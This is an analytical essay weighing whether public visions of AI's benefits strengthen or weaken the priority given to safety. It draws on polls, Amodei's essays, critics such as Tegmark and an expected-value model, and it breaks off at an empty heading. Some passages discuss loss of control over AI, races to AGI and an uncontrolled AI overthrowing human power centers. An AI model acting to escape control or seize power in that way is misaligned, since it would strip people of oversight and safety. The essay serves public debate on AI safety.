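# Whether Publicizing AI's Benefits Helps or Harms the Priority Given to Safety

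## What the dispute is about and how the priority of safety can be measured

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring large benefits, such as faster medical research, and serious dangers, up to the loss of human control over the systems. Anyone who addresses the public about it has to decide how much to say about the benefits. Company leaders and some safety advocates tend to argue that a vivid picture of a good future gives people a reason to get safety right. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that fear is not enough of a motive and that "we need hope as well". Critics answer that such pictures weaken the public and political urgency on which safety depends. Those who work in AI safety object mainly that the pictures assume the hardest part, keeping the systems under control, is already done. Critics outside the field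 are more likely to distrust the whole genre. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, likens talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work) to religious prophecy.

Both answers are claims about how hearing a message affects people's willingness to act. Evidence can bear on these claims once the message, the people and the kind of willingness are specified.

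### Messages and alignment

A benefit message is any public statement that describes what advanced AI could do for people. Suppose a company posts: "Within ten years AI will find treatments for most cancers, and every child will have a private tutor." This is a benefit-only message, because it does not mention what must go right first. A second company posts: "AI could find treatments for most cancers within ten years. Before that, developers must learn to check that systems more capable than their makers still do as they are told, and nobody yet knows how." This is a conditional vision, because it states which safety problem developers must solve first and that they have not solved it. Many real messages fall between the two. For example, Amodei's essay describes a world "if everything goes right", which sets a condition but does not specify what has to go right.

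The second post describes a problem of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers do not all use the word this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have, so much research in practice uses a plainer definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes an even looser sense, in which an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and aligning it comes down to making it better at its tasks.

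A reader who has the loose sense in mind can mistake a message about AI's benefits for news of progress on safety, since an AI that cures cancer is plainly doing what people want. The word "reliably" is needed because a system may handle ordinary requests well and still misbehave in unfamiliar circumstances, or when a user words a request to trick it into producing harmful text.

Safety also covers more than alignment, because people can do harm with a system that obeys them perfectly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A conditional vision of AI's benefits that mentions only alignment therefore leaves out the danger that worries more Americans.

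### Four measures that people run together

The priority given to safety is how much speed, money or other goals people or institutions will give up to make AI safe. A message helps if it makes its audience willing to give up more, and harms if it makes them willing to give up less. Participants in the debate often use other measures as stand-ins, including four that should be distinguished: perceived risk, the rank of safety among public issues, support for rules when they slow AI development or reduce its benefits, and actual decisions about money, laws and releases.

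Perceived risk is how likely or how serious people think the dangers are. It is easy to ask about, and in the Quinnipiac poll 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the choice of scale can distort the results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures perceived benefits and perceived risks with two separate sets of four questions, because the two "need not be opposite ends of a single scale". By contrast, a question in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses one seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". If a benefit message makes someone more hopeful but no less afraid, they can only show the change on that scale by moving away from "risk", and an analyst would then wrongly report that perceived risk had fallen.

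People can fear AI without ranking safety high among public issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but nearly all of them left AI out of their two top issues. Among all respondents, 6% named it.

Ranks also depend on the polling method. AP-NORC (2025), in *2026: The public's priorities and expectations*, let people name up to five priorities for the government in their own words, and economic concerns dominated. Pew Research Center (2026) charts the shares of Americans who call each of thirteen listed problems "very big", and AI is not on the list. After the midterm elections of November 2026, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centers had been a major factor for over half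 of voters. But CBS News (2026) also reported that the economy came first when voters had to pick the single most important issue from a list. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes polling by the firm Blue Rose Research that put AI above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. A rank is relative, so AI can drop down a list because food prices rose, without anyone caring less about AI. A voter who names AI may also be thinking of jobs or a nearby data center, so a high rank for AI doesn't necessarily mean that voters give safety a high priority.

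Support for rules that require a sacrifice comes closest to the definition of priority, provided that the question states the sacrifice. Many questions don't state one. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of Americans say AI is developing "too fast", but they could say so without giving anything up. The Quinnipiac poll did specify a sacrifice, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support was lower when the sacrifice was larger. Offered four options on the pace of development, 30% of the same sample chose a halt to powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

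The form of the question also matters. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans what should happen to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest and let them pick three answers. Putting safety above growth drew 44%, and slowing development for safety drew 27%. These shares are far below 86%, but respondents who pick three answers have to choose among the proposals, while a yes-or-no question lets them approve of everything. Asking about degrees of restriction also helps. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averages three items into a score for slowing AI down and three others into a score for banning advanced AI, so a person can favor a slowdown and reject a ban.

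All these wordings mention lost speed, but none mentions a lost benefit, which limits their use in this dispute. Few people feel slower AI development as a personal sacrifice. More would feel that way about a cancer treatment arriving two years later, and a message about AI's benefits brings that kind of loss to mind.

Actual decisions are what governments, companies and funders do, such as how much they spend on safety research, which laws they pass and whether they hold back a release. The other measures ultimately matter because they bear on these decisions, which are also the hardest to trace to any message. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) groups government actions, including the American executive order on AI safety of October 2023 and the British safety summit a month later, with expert statements and opinion surveys. It finds that they "all point in the same direction", towards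 a rising perceived cost of uncontrolled AI. But these measures can diverge. Amodei, who has a stake in political decisions about AI and is not a neutral judge, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by 2025–2026 AI opportunity, and not AI risk, was driving many of them. Still, 91% of Quinnipiac's respondents called guardrails for AI important in September 2026, and policy can favor speed even when the public is worried.

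### One message, three results

An invented example shows how much a study's result can depend on the choice of measure. A research group recruits 2,000 adults and randomly assigns 1,000 to read a neutral text about the history of printing and 1,000 to read the benefit-only message about cancer treatments and tutors. Everyone then answers the same questions.

| Question | After the neutral text | After the benefit-only message |
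|---|---|---|
| Has a favorable view of AI | 40% | 52% |
| Worries that AI could cause a catastrophe | 60% | 60% |
| Would delay more powerful systems by two years for safety tests, even if new treatments come later | 55% | 45% |

The company's communications director reads the first two rows and concludes that the message won goodwill and did no harm, since people are as worried as before. A critic reads the last row and sees that support for delay fell by ten points. Both have read the data correctly. But if the question is what people will give up for safety, the last row is the relevant measure, and on that evidence the message did harm.

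How serious the harm is depends on why support fell. People may have become complacent, meaning less willing to act on a danger because the future looks good or the problem looks handled. Or they may be as willing to act as before but have noticed that this particular rule would delay something they now want. It would help to ask whether they would also support more safety testing if it were paid for through taxes and delayed no treatment. Complacent respondents should be less supportive of that too. Respondents who dislike only the delay should not be, and a message could still raise their support for other safety policies. A single question about delay is therefore too narrow a test, though it is a better one than asking about worry.

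A pattern like the invented one appears in real data. In Anthropic's survey, people who use AI every day both at work and in private life worried less than the general public about each listed harm and were markedly less inclined to say that development should slow or stop. They hardly differed from everyone else on government involvement in AI, at 74% against 71%, so a pollster who asked only about that would have missed the gap on slowing down. The survey cannot show that liking AI makes anyone less willing to wait, because it compares different kinds of people, and these users are mostly early adopters who may have liked AI before they used it.

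### Audiences

The table describes a cross-section of the public. Lawmakers, AI staff and investors read the same posts, but each group can give up different things for safety. Members of the public can back a rule or vote on it. Lawmakers can spend money and political time. Engineers can choose what to work on or object to a release date, and investors can accept slower growth.

The same message may well push these groups in opposite directions. A promise of cures could lead voters to care more about who controls the technology and whether it works safely, while lawmakers might focus on getting the benefits before another country does. The promise might persuade safety researchers that the work is worth years of effort. Investors may read it as a sales forecast, and their money could speed up development more than safety research can match. These are only possibilities, but they mean that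 a good result with the public is not enough to justify using the message in a briefing for legislators.

The speaker may matter as well. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Amodei concedes that companies praising AI's benefits "can come off like propagandists". A company's own staff have more evidence than the public does for judging its sincerity.

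Surveys of specialists also need different questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had AI experts rate nine statements before and after a reading. It separates objections about priority (AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about") from technical doubts about whether AGI is feasible or dangerous. One statement is that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, which an engineer could agree with while still believing the danger is real. The priority group also includes the claim that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, which is a belief about risk, so even careful surveys mix priority with beliefs about risk a little.

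### What experiments and poll trends can show

In a survey experiment, researchers give respondents different texts at random and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and prior opinion, apart from small chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference. The control group reads a neutral text or none at all. Survey experiments are the standard way to detect a framing effect, which is a change in opinion caused by which side of a subject a text stresses.

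*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives a short example from a related subject. In a survey, AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest model has subjective experience. The three conditions were a control, one without safeguards and one with safeguards. Respondents rated their support for the project on a five-point scale. The answers differed clearly by condition, and researchers and the public gave different answers on average. That difference in averages does not show whether a text changes one audience's answers more than the other's. Answering that requires comparing the two changes, which statisticians call a test of interaction. The same test is needed to support a claim that a benefit message works on voters and backfires on engineers.

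A survey's sample size limits how small a change it can detect. In the invented case, with 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between the groups is a little over four percentage points. The ten-point fall in support for delay is well outside that margin. But worry could easily have fallen by three or four points even though the survey found it at 60% in both groups.

The choice of control group also determines which practical question the experiment can answer. Using a neutral text as the control shows the message's effect compared with saying nothing. A writer who has already decided to mention benefits, and is choosing between a benefit-only message and a conditional vision, needs an experiment that compares those two directly. Whichever comparison researchers make, they usually collect answers minutes after a single reading. The effect may fade within days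 or disappear once people hear the other side's reply, and choosing delay in a survey doesn't show that someone would vote for it.

A poll trend has the opposite strengths. It records opinion as it forms in ordinary life, after months of news, advertising and conversation, and it can show whether concern is rising or falling, but not why. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. Those workers were exposed to layoffs, new products, press coverage and the companies' own promises during the same twelve months, and the trend can't show how much of the rise each caused.

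A flat trend in national concern is weak evidence that opinion hasn't changed, because opposite shifts in two groups can cancel out. Pew's figures on inflation show this. The share of Americans who called inflation a very big problem was 62% in May 2024 and 66% in April 2026. Between those dates the presidency changed parties, and the share fell from 80% to 55% among Republicans and those who lean Republican, while it rose from 46% to 74% among Democrats and those who lean Democratic. If years of benefit messages had calmed one half of the public about AI and alarmed the other half, the national total could look just as stable.

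## The case that a positive vision strengthens safety

Amodei made the case for publicizing AI's benefits at length in *Machines of Loving Grace*, posted on his website in October 2024. Until then he had spoken mostly about AI's dangers, and some people had concluded that he was a pessimist. He replied that he concentrates on the risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. He thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad the outcome could be.

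### Amodei's rationale and his earlier silence

The essay covers the five to ten years after the arrival of what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He describes what such systems could do for physical and mental health, poor countries, government and working life. He goes into detail because he thinks a concrete vision advances discussion more than a hedged and abstract one. He argues that fear is not enough and that people also need "something we're fighting for", an outcome that leaves everyone better off and persuades them to rise above their squabbles. He ends by admitting that he doesn't know whether this future is realistic, and says that reaching it would take a huge effort, including work by AI companies to prevent the risks.

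He also explains why he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits before. He thought focusing on the risks gave them more leverage, because market forces will deliver the technology and many of its benefits anyway, while the risks depend on what people do. He also didn't want to look like a propagandist or seem to be distracting people from the downsides. He disliked how AI leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. And he thought the "sci-fi" tone of talk about uploaded minds and space exploration makes people take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

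A careful writer can address most of these worries by choosing a plainer tone, nearer examples or a different speaker. The point about leverage is harder to answer because it applies however well the message is written. If the market will deliver the benefits anyway, describing them does little to bring them about and is useful mainly for changing what people do about the risks. Amodei seems to accept this, since he expected to go on talking mostly about risks.

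In January 2026 Amodei returned to the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about AI's dangers. He wrote that he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for", and that both AI accelerationists, who want faster development, and safety advocates had oddly failed to do so. He extended his warning about grandiosity to prophecies of doom, which he considered as unhelpful as prophecies of salvation. He still held that a "hugely better world" is within reach if people act decisively and carefully. But he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", and thought the pace could be moderated only slightly. So the effort he hopes to inspire consists mostly of research, targeted rules and restraint by companies. A positive message could inspire that effort without making the public more willing to accept a long delay.

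### Earlier proponents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about misaligned AI, had made a related argument fifteen years earlier, in posts that the *Fun theory* page on the forum LessWrong dates to January 2009. He worried that if every picture of the future looks like a terrible place to live, people will lose the motivation to build one. He also argued that people tend to assume any advanced mind would value novelty, challenge and happiness, so they expect a future run by machines to be worth something whatever the machines' goals are. Spelling out what makes a life worth living shows that it takes many things at once, which a machine with arbitrary goals would be very unlikely to preserve. On this reasoning, a detailed picture of a good future strengthens the case for alignment because it lists what a misaligned system would destroy.

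In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky advises writers depicting a utopia to imagine a typical day for someone who has already adapted to it, rather than the moment of hearing the good news. A poor peasant would be delighted to learn that he never has to work again, but he might be less delighted two months later.

The term "existential hope" comes from Cotton-Barratt and Ord's (2015) short paper on definitions, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. An existential risk is, roughly, a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole long-term future. The paper defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, which is the total value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. It also defines the opposite, an event that leaves much more expected value than before, and gives the origin of life as a likely example. Existential hope is the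 chance of such an event. The paper does not claim that hearing about good futures changes what people do.

When Allison Duettmann founded the website Existentialhope.com, she wrote in Quartz's *"Existential Hope" is the website the world needs* that optimistic visions "motivate us to act" more than dystopian ones do. She did not think a vision was enough by itself. Moore (2018) quotes her as saying that the change of outlook has to come with "action items and tools that spark action". The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, now runs Existential Hope as a program with a podcast and fellowships. It held a workshop in San Francisco in February 2023 to clarify what positive futures might look like. In *2023 Existential Hope Day*, Erkers (2023) concluded from the discussions that people should keep both risks and opportunities in view.

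In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky asks why so few people try to describe one. He looked for an academic field that studies good futures and found mainly literary scholars, many of whom preferred to discuss dystopias. His explanation is that detailed utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because everyone seems to live the same way, and alien because too much has changed at once. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, chess and tennis. Karnofsky agrees that each sentence of the description sounds like an improvement on life today, but when he pictures the whole, he sees fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

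In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, offered prizes for positive visions of a future with AGI. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* set the scene in 2045, with AGI at least five years old, no major wars, and a future that is "looking bright". Entrants had to supply a timeline, two short stories and a piece of art or music, and to answer a list of questions, the first of which was how their world had kept AGI safe and controlled. A good answer brings an entry close to a conditional vision, because the entrant has to name the problems that people solved on the way. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* reports about 150 entries and twenty finalists.

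One of the organizers' motives is in tension with the aim of strengthening safety. They feared that vivid pictures of AI risk make people react to the mere possibility of disaster, however unlikely, and turn against the technology altogether. Future of Life Institute staff argued that telling people much can be done to reduce the danger would not fix this, because it gives them no good reason for "tolerating any level of risk in the first place". Describing AI's benefits was meant to supply that reason. But people who tolerate more risk for the sake of the benefits will probably give up less to reduce it. Such a message could still do some good if blanket hostility to AI was blocking workable safety rules, but that is a different argument from the one about hope.

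### Four claims in one rationale

These writers combine four claims about a positive vision: it motivates effort, widens the coalition for safety beyond people who fear AI, gives people a shared goal, and shows them what is at stake. Each claim depends on different facts, so any one could be true even if the others are false.

The first argument is about motivation, and holds that people work harder on safety when they can picture what they would gain. This requires that hope lead people to act and not just improve their mood, which psychological experiments could test. Their actions must also serve safety. An engineer inspired by the prospect of curing cancer could join a team that tests AI systems or one that makes them more powerful, and in either job could sincerely claim to be working towards the world in Amodei's essay. A message that names the remaining safety work can make people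 more likely to choose it, as Duettmann's insistence on action items suggests.

*Imaginative Hope* (2024), an article on political philosophy, argues that imagining themselves living in the future they want can make people's hope more practically valuable when their goal requires collective action over a long time. Making AI safe requires collective action, but it may not take a long time. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be only one or two years away, and people who expect the decisive period to be that short have less need of something to keep them going for decades.

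A positive vision could bring more people into a coalition for safety. Many people don't fear AI, or fear it less than they fear illness and poverty, and some of them might support safety measures as the way to get treatments they want. This works only if they find the vision attractive, believe that unsolved safety problems stand in its way, and stay in the coalition when a safety measure delays those treatments.

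It is hard to describe a future that most people find attractive. Karnofsky tested the most appealing utopias he could find, along with some he wrote himself, on several hundred people, and none averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. They rated highest a world in which people may do whatever they like so long as they don't interfere with others, and everyone can afford whatever they want. This surprised him, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia centered on government did badly. But these utopias described whole societies, and people can welcome better cancer treatment without adopting a new way of life, so narrow promises may recruit more people than broad ones. Amodei concedes that his own broad vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with".

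A message that describes only AI's benefits doesn't show that safety problems stand in the way of them, so it can make people like AI without making them support safety. Heavy AI users in Anthropic's survey were also reluctant to slow development. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that new supporters of safety would remain supportive once someone proposed a delay.

Proponents also say that people can't coordinate unless they know where they are going. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that you can't steer towards positive futures "if you're not imagining them". The Foresight Institute's program has the same purpose, and the institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast* calls it a "North Star" for mapping "the futures worth aiming for".

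A target can coordinate people only if it is specific enough to rule out some choices and still acceptable to most of those who have to act. Karnofsky thinks these requirements conflict. An abstract vision built on freedom offends few people, but they can't picture it, and a vision they can picture soon sounds dull or oppressive. Proponents of positive visions already offer several different targets. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* presents one future built on "Tool AI", controllable systems that speed up progress without replacing humans, and another built on decentralized, defensive technology development. Amodei's vision includes a coalition of democracies that uses its lead in AI to isolate its worst adversaries until they accept its terms. Many people in those democracies may share that target, but the Chinese government, whose cooperation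 on safety could matter a great deal, has no reason to.

The target must also be reachable from where people are now. In the comments under the worldbuilding announcement, one reader warned that contestants would describe good futures by setting the uncontrollable facts to "easy mode", for example by assuming that AI improves slowly or that alignment turns out to be simple. He compared it to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. Their stories would feature a less infectious virus and better vaccines, and a government that based its plans on them might impose lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too mild to stop the disease. He advised contestants to start from a realistic future and show the actions that would steer it somewhere good, however difficult.

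### When a larger prize favors safety

The remaining claim, about stakes, looks the most secure of the four. Karnofsky writes that people who never consider how good the future could be are liable to miss "the full importance of what's at stake". In a small model, a more valuable future justifies greater sacrifices for some safety measures but not for others, although a general rule seems to follow from Karnofsky's point.

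Suppose AI development ends in either a good outcome or a catastrophe. Let p be the chance of the good outcome, V its value, and L the loss in a catastrophe, with V and L both measured against the world today. A safety measure raises p by D, but it takes time, and the delay loses a share d of V.

Without the measure, the expected value is pV − (1 − p)L. With it, the expected value is (p + D)(1 − d)V − (1 − p − D)L. Subtracting the first from the second shows that the measure is worth taking when

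D(V + L) > (p + D)dV

The left side is the gain from safety, which is an extra chance D of getting V and avoiding L. The right side is the value lost to delay, which people lose only in the futures that turn out well. V appears on both sides because a better future increases both the gain from protecting it and the loss from postponing it.

In this invented example, the chance of a good outcome is 80% (p = 0.8), and a testing rule would raise it to 82% (D = 0.02). A catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units (L = 100). The table compares the rule's gain with the loss from delay in two cases, where the delay forfeits 3% and 2% of the good outcome's value.

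| Value of the good outcome (V) | Gain from safety | Cost if delay forfeits 3% | Cost if delay forfeits 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2.46 | 1.64 |
| 435 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.13 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 24.6 | 16.4 |
| 10,000 | 202 | 246 | 164 |

With a 3% loss, the rule is worth taking when the good outcome is worth 100, breaks even at about 435, and is no longer worth taking at 1,000. On these numbers, a reader who accepted the rule should reject it after coming to believe that AI's benefits would be ten times larger. With a 2% loss, the rule is worth taking at every value, by a margin that grows as the good outcome improves.

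The reason is easiest to see when V is so large that L hardly matters. An 82% chance of getting 97% of V is worth 79.5% of V, slightly less than an 80% chance of getting all of it. An 82% chance of getting 98% is worth 80.4%, slightly more. V cancels out of both comparisons. In general, a larger V favors the measure when d is smaller than D/(p + D), here about 2.4%, and counts against it when d is larger. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise define catastrophes by the fraction of expected value lost, which doesn't depend on the total.

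The more valuable the good outcome, the shorter the delay this reader should accept, even when the measure is still worthwhile. If the outcome is worth 100, the reader should accept a delay that loses up to 4.9% of that value. If it is worth 1,000, the limit is 2.7%. If each year of waiting lost 1%, the longest acceptable delay would fall from almost five years to less than three. The reader would still give up more value in the second case (27 units rather than 4.9), but policy debates are usually about months and years.

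The result is different for safety measures that cost money but cause no delay. Suppose a research program adds the same two percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, delays nothing, and costs 5 units in taxes. If the good outcome is worth 100, the gain is only 4 and the program isn't worth funding, but at 1,000 the gain is 22 and it is well worth funding. A writer who wants support for safety research can therefore appeal to larger benefits from AI with more confidence than one arguing for a pause.

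For measures that do cause delay, the result depends on whose benefits the message describes. Someone who expects to enjoy them equally in each of the next thirty years loses about 3.3% from a one-year delay, which is above the 2.4% limit. A patient who will die without a new treatment this year may lose everything. But someone who cares equally about people living over the next thousand years loses only 0.1%, and for that person larger benefits are a strong reason for caution. Karnofsky made his point about stakes with humanity's long-run future in mind, and it holds on that scale. Amodei kept to benefits that could arrive within a decade, partly to avoid sounding like science fiction. His examples are easier to believe and to want, but they also make a delay feel like a serious loss.

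A worse catastrophe strengthens only the case for safety, since L appears only on that side of the inequality. With the good outcome worth 1,000 and a 3% loss from delay, the testing rule becomes worth adopting again once the loss from catastrophe exceeds 230 units. This supports describing the best and worst outcomes together, which fits Amodei's belief that people underestimate both. But the model assumes that the message doesn't change p. Readers who also come to think the good outcome is more likely will expect to lose more from delay. Real readers also don't calculate expected values, so the inequality shows which attitude would fit their beliefs but can't predict how they will respond.

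The share lost through delay can be far larger for a company or a government than for the world as a whole, because a rival may take the prize first. If a developer expects to lose half of the prize by waiting a year, then under the testing rule that developer loses 41 units and gains 4 when the prize is worth 100, and loses 410 and gains 22 when it is worth 1,000. Amodei describes something like this when he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to impose any restraint. He proposes denying authoritarian states advanced chips for a few years, so that democracies have time to build AI more carefully, and putting the democracies' own companies under common rules. If that worked, a cautious developer would lose less by waiting. But on these invented numbers, the loss would have to fall from half of the prize to under 2.4% of it before a bigger prize gave that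 developer more reason to wait.

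## The case that promising benefits weakens safety

*Machines of Loving Grace* drew criticism within days, much of it from people who share Amodei's worry about AI's dangers. Their objections and those of critics who distrust the whole industry amount to four claims about the effects of promising benefits. Readers may come to assume that alignment will succeed. The promised benefits may become a reason to hurry. Companies may use the promise to raise money and resist regulation. And benefits may take up space and attention that would otherwise go to risks. Many of the replies defend Amodei's motives, but this doesn't answer these claims, because a sincere author can still have a bad effect on readers.

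### Taking alignment for granted

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked the essay but noted in *AI #86*, an issue of his weekly commentary, that Amodei "assumes a can opener". The phrase comes from a joke in which an economist stranded on an island with tinned food solves the problem by assuming a can opener. Amodei's assumption is that AI will be aligned. He discusses alignment in a note on what might limit AI's achievements, where he writes that an aligned AI would not break laws or harm people to get results faster, and that an unaligned one would bring the discussion back to risks.

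Zvi accepts thought experiments that set a problem aside, but he worries that a reader could easily take the essay for "a baseline scenario", when he thinks that by default nobody will have solved alignment. The essay also assumes that for five years or more after powerful AI arrives, the world stays economically normal and the systems don't become much more capable, which he would find very surprising.

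Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a harsher version of the objection in comments that Zvi reprints. He compared the essay to a description of the wonderful light shows people could create if they could shape nuclear explosions at will. "Building the nuke is not the hard part, it's controlling the explosion," he wrote. He thinks nobody can forecast the benefits while setting alignment aside, because the forecast already includes enormous progress in controlling AI, and he doesn't see where that progress would come from.

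Zvi thinks the analogy goes too far, but he agrees that the assumption is too vague. Amodei never specifies how people control the AI, so different parts of the essay can assume different and even incompatible methods. This most weakens the discussion of government, where Amodei assumes that AI systems obey people and then asks whether democracies or autocracies will prevail. But how people achieve control could largely determine who has power afterwards. If control required a single project to supervise every powerful system, for example, whoever ran that project would already be dominant.

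Readers also disagreed about whether Amodei was making a forecast. He had called his picture of the future tame and added that tameness is good for society. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, objected that a prediction should state what is likely, regardless of what society is ready to hear. Another reader replied that Amodei was describing the future he wanted. If people who follow AI closely can't agree on whether a text is a hope or a forecast, casual readers may well forget that the benefits it describes are conditional.

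Amodei's defenders can point out that he wrote "if everything goes right". This shows that he didn't hide the assumption, but Zvi's complaint is that readers can easily forget an assumption even when it is stated. A better reply is that people often understand a condition after reading it once. People who read a retirement brochure, for example, don't conclude that they have already saved the money. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, evidently kept the condition in mind, since she read the essay as a lower bound on what AI could do once the biggest dangers were gone. But she thinks about those dangers for a living, so she may not be a typical reader. If ordinary readers also keep the condition in mind, the objection fails.

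How much harm the assumption does depends partly on how likely it is to come true. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defended the essay as a necessary answer to the question "What future are we fighting for?" He put the chance that the problem of controlling AI is tractable at 97%, though he gave a 25% chance that nobody solves it. Zvi found the 97% absurd and pointed out that Anthropic itself has expressed far more uncertainty. Liron Shapira, a podcast host who considers the problem intractable, accused Amodei of distracting readers from a "rotten assumption". Someone with Critch's odds could consider a reader who takes success for granted somewhat overconfident, while Shapira would think that reader has missed the main fact about AI.

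Critch also conceded that the essay was not the best reading for someone writing laws. He thought its most important audience was the people building AI, who need a common aim. They are better placed than legislators to notice that the essay leaves out the hard part, but they are also the people a vivid description of AI's benefits could most directly encourage to build faster.

### A prize worth racing for

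Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's essay in October 2024 with *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). It attacks Amodei's "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot. The benefits are therefore partly a reward that the leading side can offer or withhold, which makes it important to lead. Tegmark reads "scaling quickly" as code for racing to build AGI.

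Tegmark argues that if the West adopts this strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will then neglect safety to get ahead. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone can control it. Both sides would then lose as soon as either finished, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

Much of his article defends that expectation. He writes that most current alignment work trains language models not to say bad things, which doesn't ensure that they don't want bad things. He expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, code and other tools, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish an actual plan. He rejects the excuse that a company might keep its plan secret from competitors, since a company that lost the race would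 still prefer its rival's AGI to be under control.

If Tegmark is right about control, nobody can collect the prize, so its size makes no difference to whether racing is wise. A large prize tempts only those who expect to control what they build. The racing objection is therefore connected to the one about alignment, because a text that makes success look assured also makes the race look winnable, and the two effects could be much larger together than either alone.

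Foreign governments can read the essay too. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global risks, pointed out that states facing permanent inferiority might respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or blockades instead of giving up. Zvi quotes Belfield's caricature of the plan, in which the essay's author tells the Chinese Communist Party about a long-term project of containment and regime change and politely asks it not to interfere. A plan that looks to an American reader like an offer to share cures for disease might look to an official in Beijing like a threat and a reason to speed up AI development.

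Promising large benefits from AGI can also crowd out other research. The starkest version of the reasoning, identified in the Perry World House essay, is that if AGI can solve every scientific problem, then building it is "the only scientific problem that matters". Someone who accepts this has little reason to fund anything else. Safety research would regain its priority only if they also accepted that an uncontrolled AGI solves nothing.

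Some American officials do talk about a race. In a late 2024 newsletter, the Future of Life Institute reported that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Tegmark objected to that too. But the recommendation doesn't show that descriptions of cures led to it, because fear of a Chinese lead could have led to the same proposal on its own.

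Amodei believes that market forces will deliver the technology anyway, and by January 2026 he was arguing that others would go ahead if one developer stopped. If everyone is already moving as fast as they can, describing the benefits does little to speed them up. But this argument is hard to reconcile with his hope that the essay would move people to act, since a description that can inspire safety work could also persuade a minister to speed up development.

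People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about racing to build it, because they fear different outcomes. Someone who thinks permanent authoritarian rule is more likely than loss of control may accept a race as the lesser evil. Tegmark argues that a race offers no protection from tyranny, because an uncontrolled AI would overthrow the American government and every other human power center. This disagreement does not depend on promises of benefits such as cancer cures.

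Tegmark himself uses benefits to argue against racing. He calls the potential of "tool AI", the controllable systems his institute also promotes, "absolutely stunning". His examples include new medicines, fewer road deaths, cleaner energy and customized education. He thinks tool AI can deliver nearly everything people are excited about, and that it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for beneficial AGI.

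Under his proposal, governments would permit AI tools that meet national safety standards and keep AGI off the market until its makers could show that it is controllable. He points out that regulators already set numerical limits for other technologies, accepting jet engines with a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour and nuclear reactors with a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. A company that wanted to profit from AGI would have to solve the control problem first.

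Tegmark counts only controllable systems as tools, so developers would still have to find out which ones qualify. But his article shows that describing benefits need not encourage a race, because the effect depends on which technology the writer says will deliver them. If readers believe that controllable systems can cure diseases, they will see much less harm in delaying AGI, and the promised cures will no longer be a reason to hurry.

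### Sales and regulation

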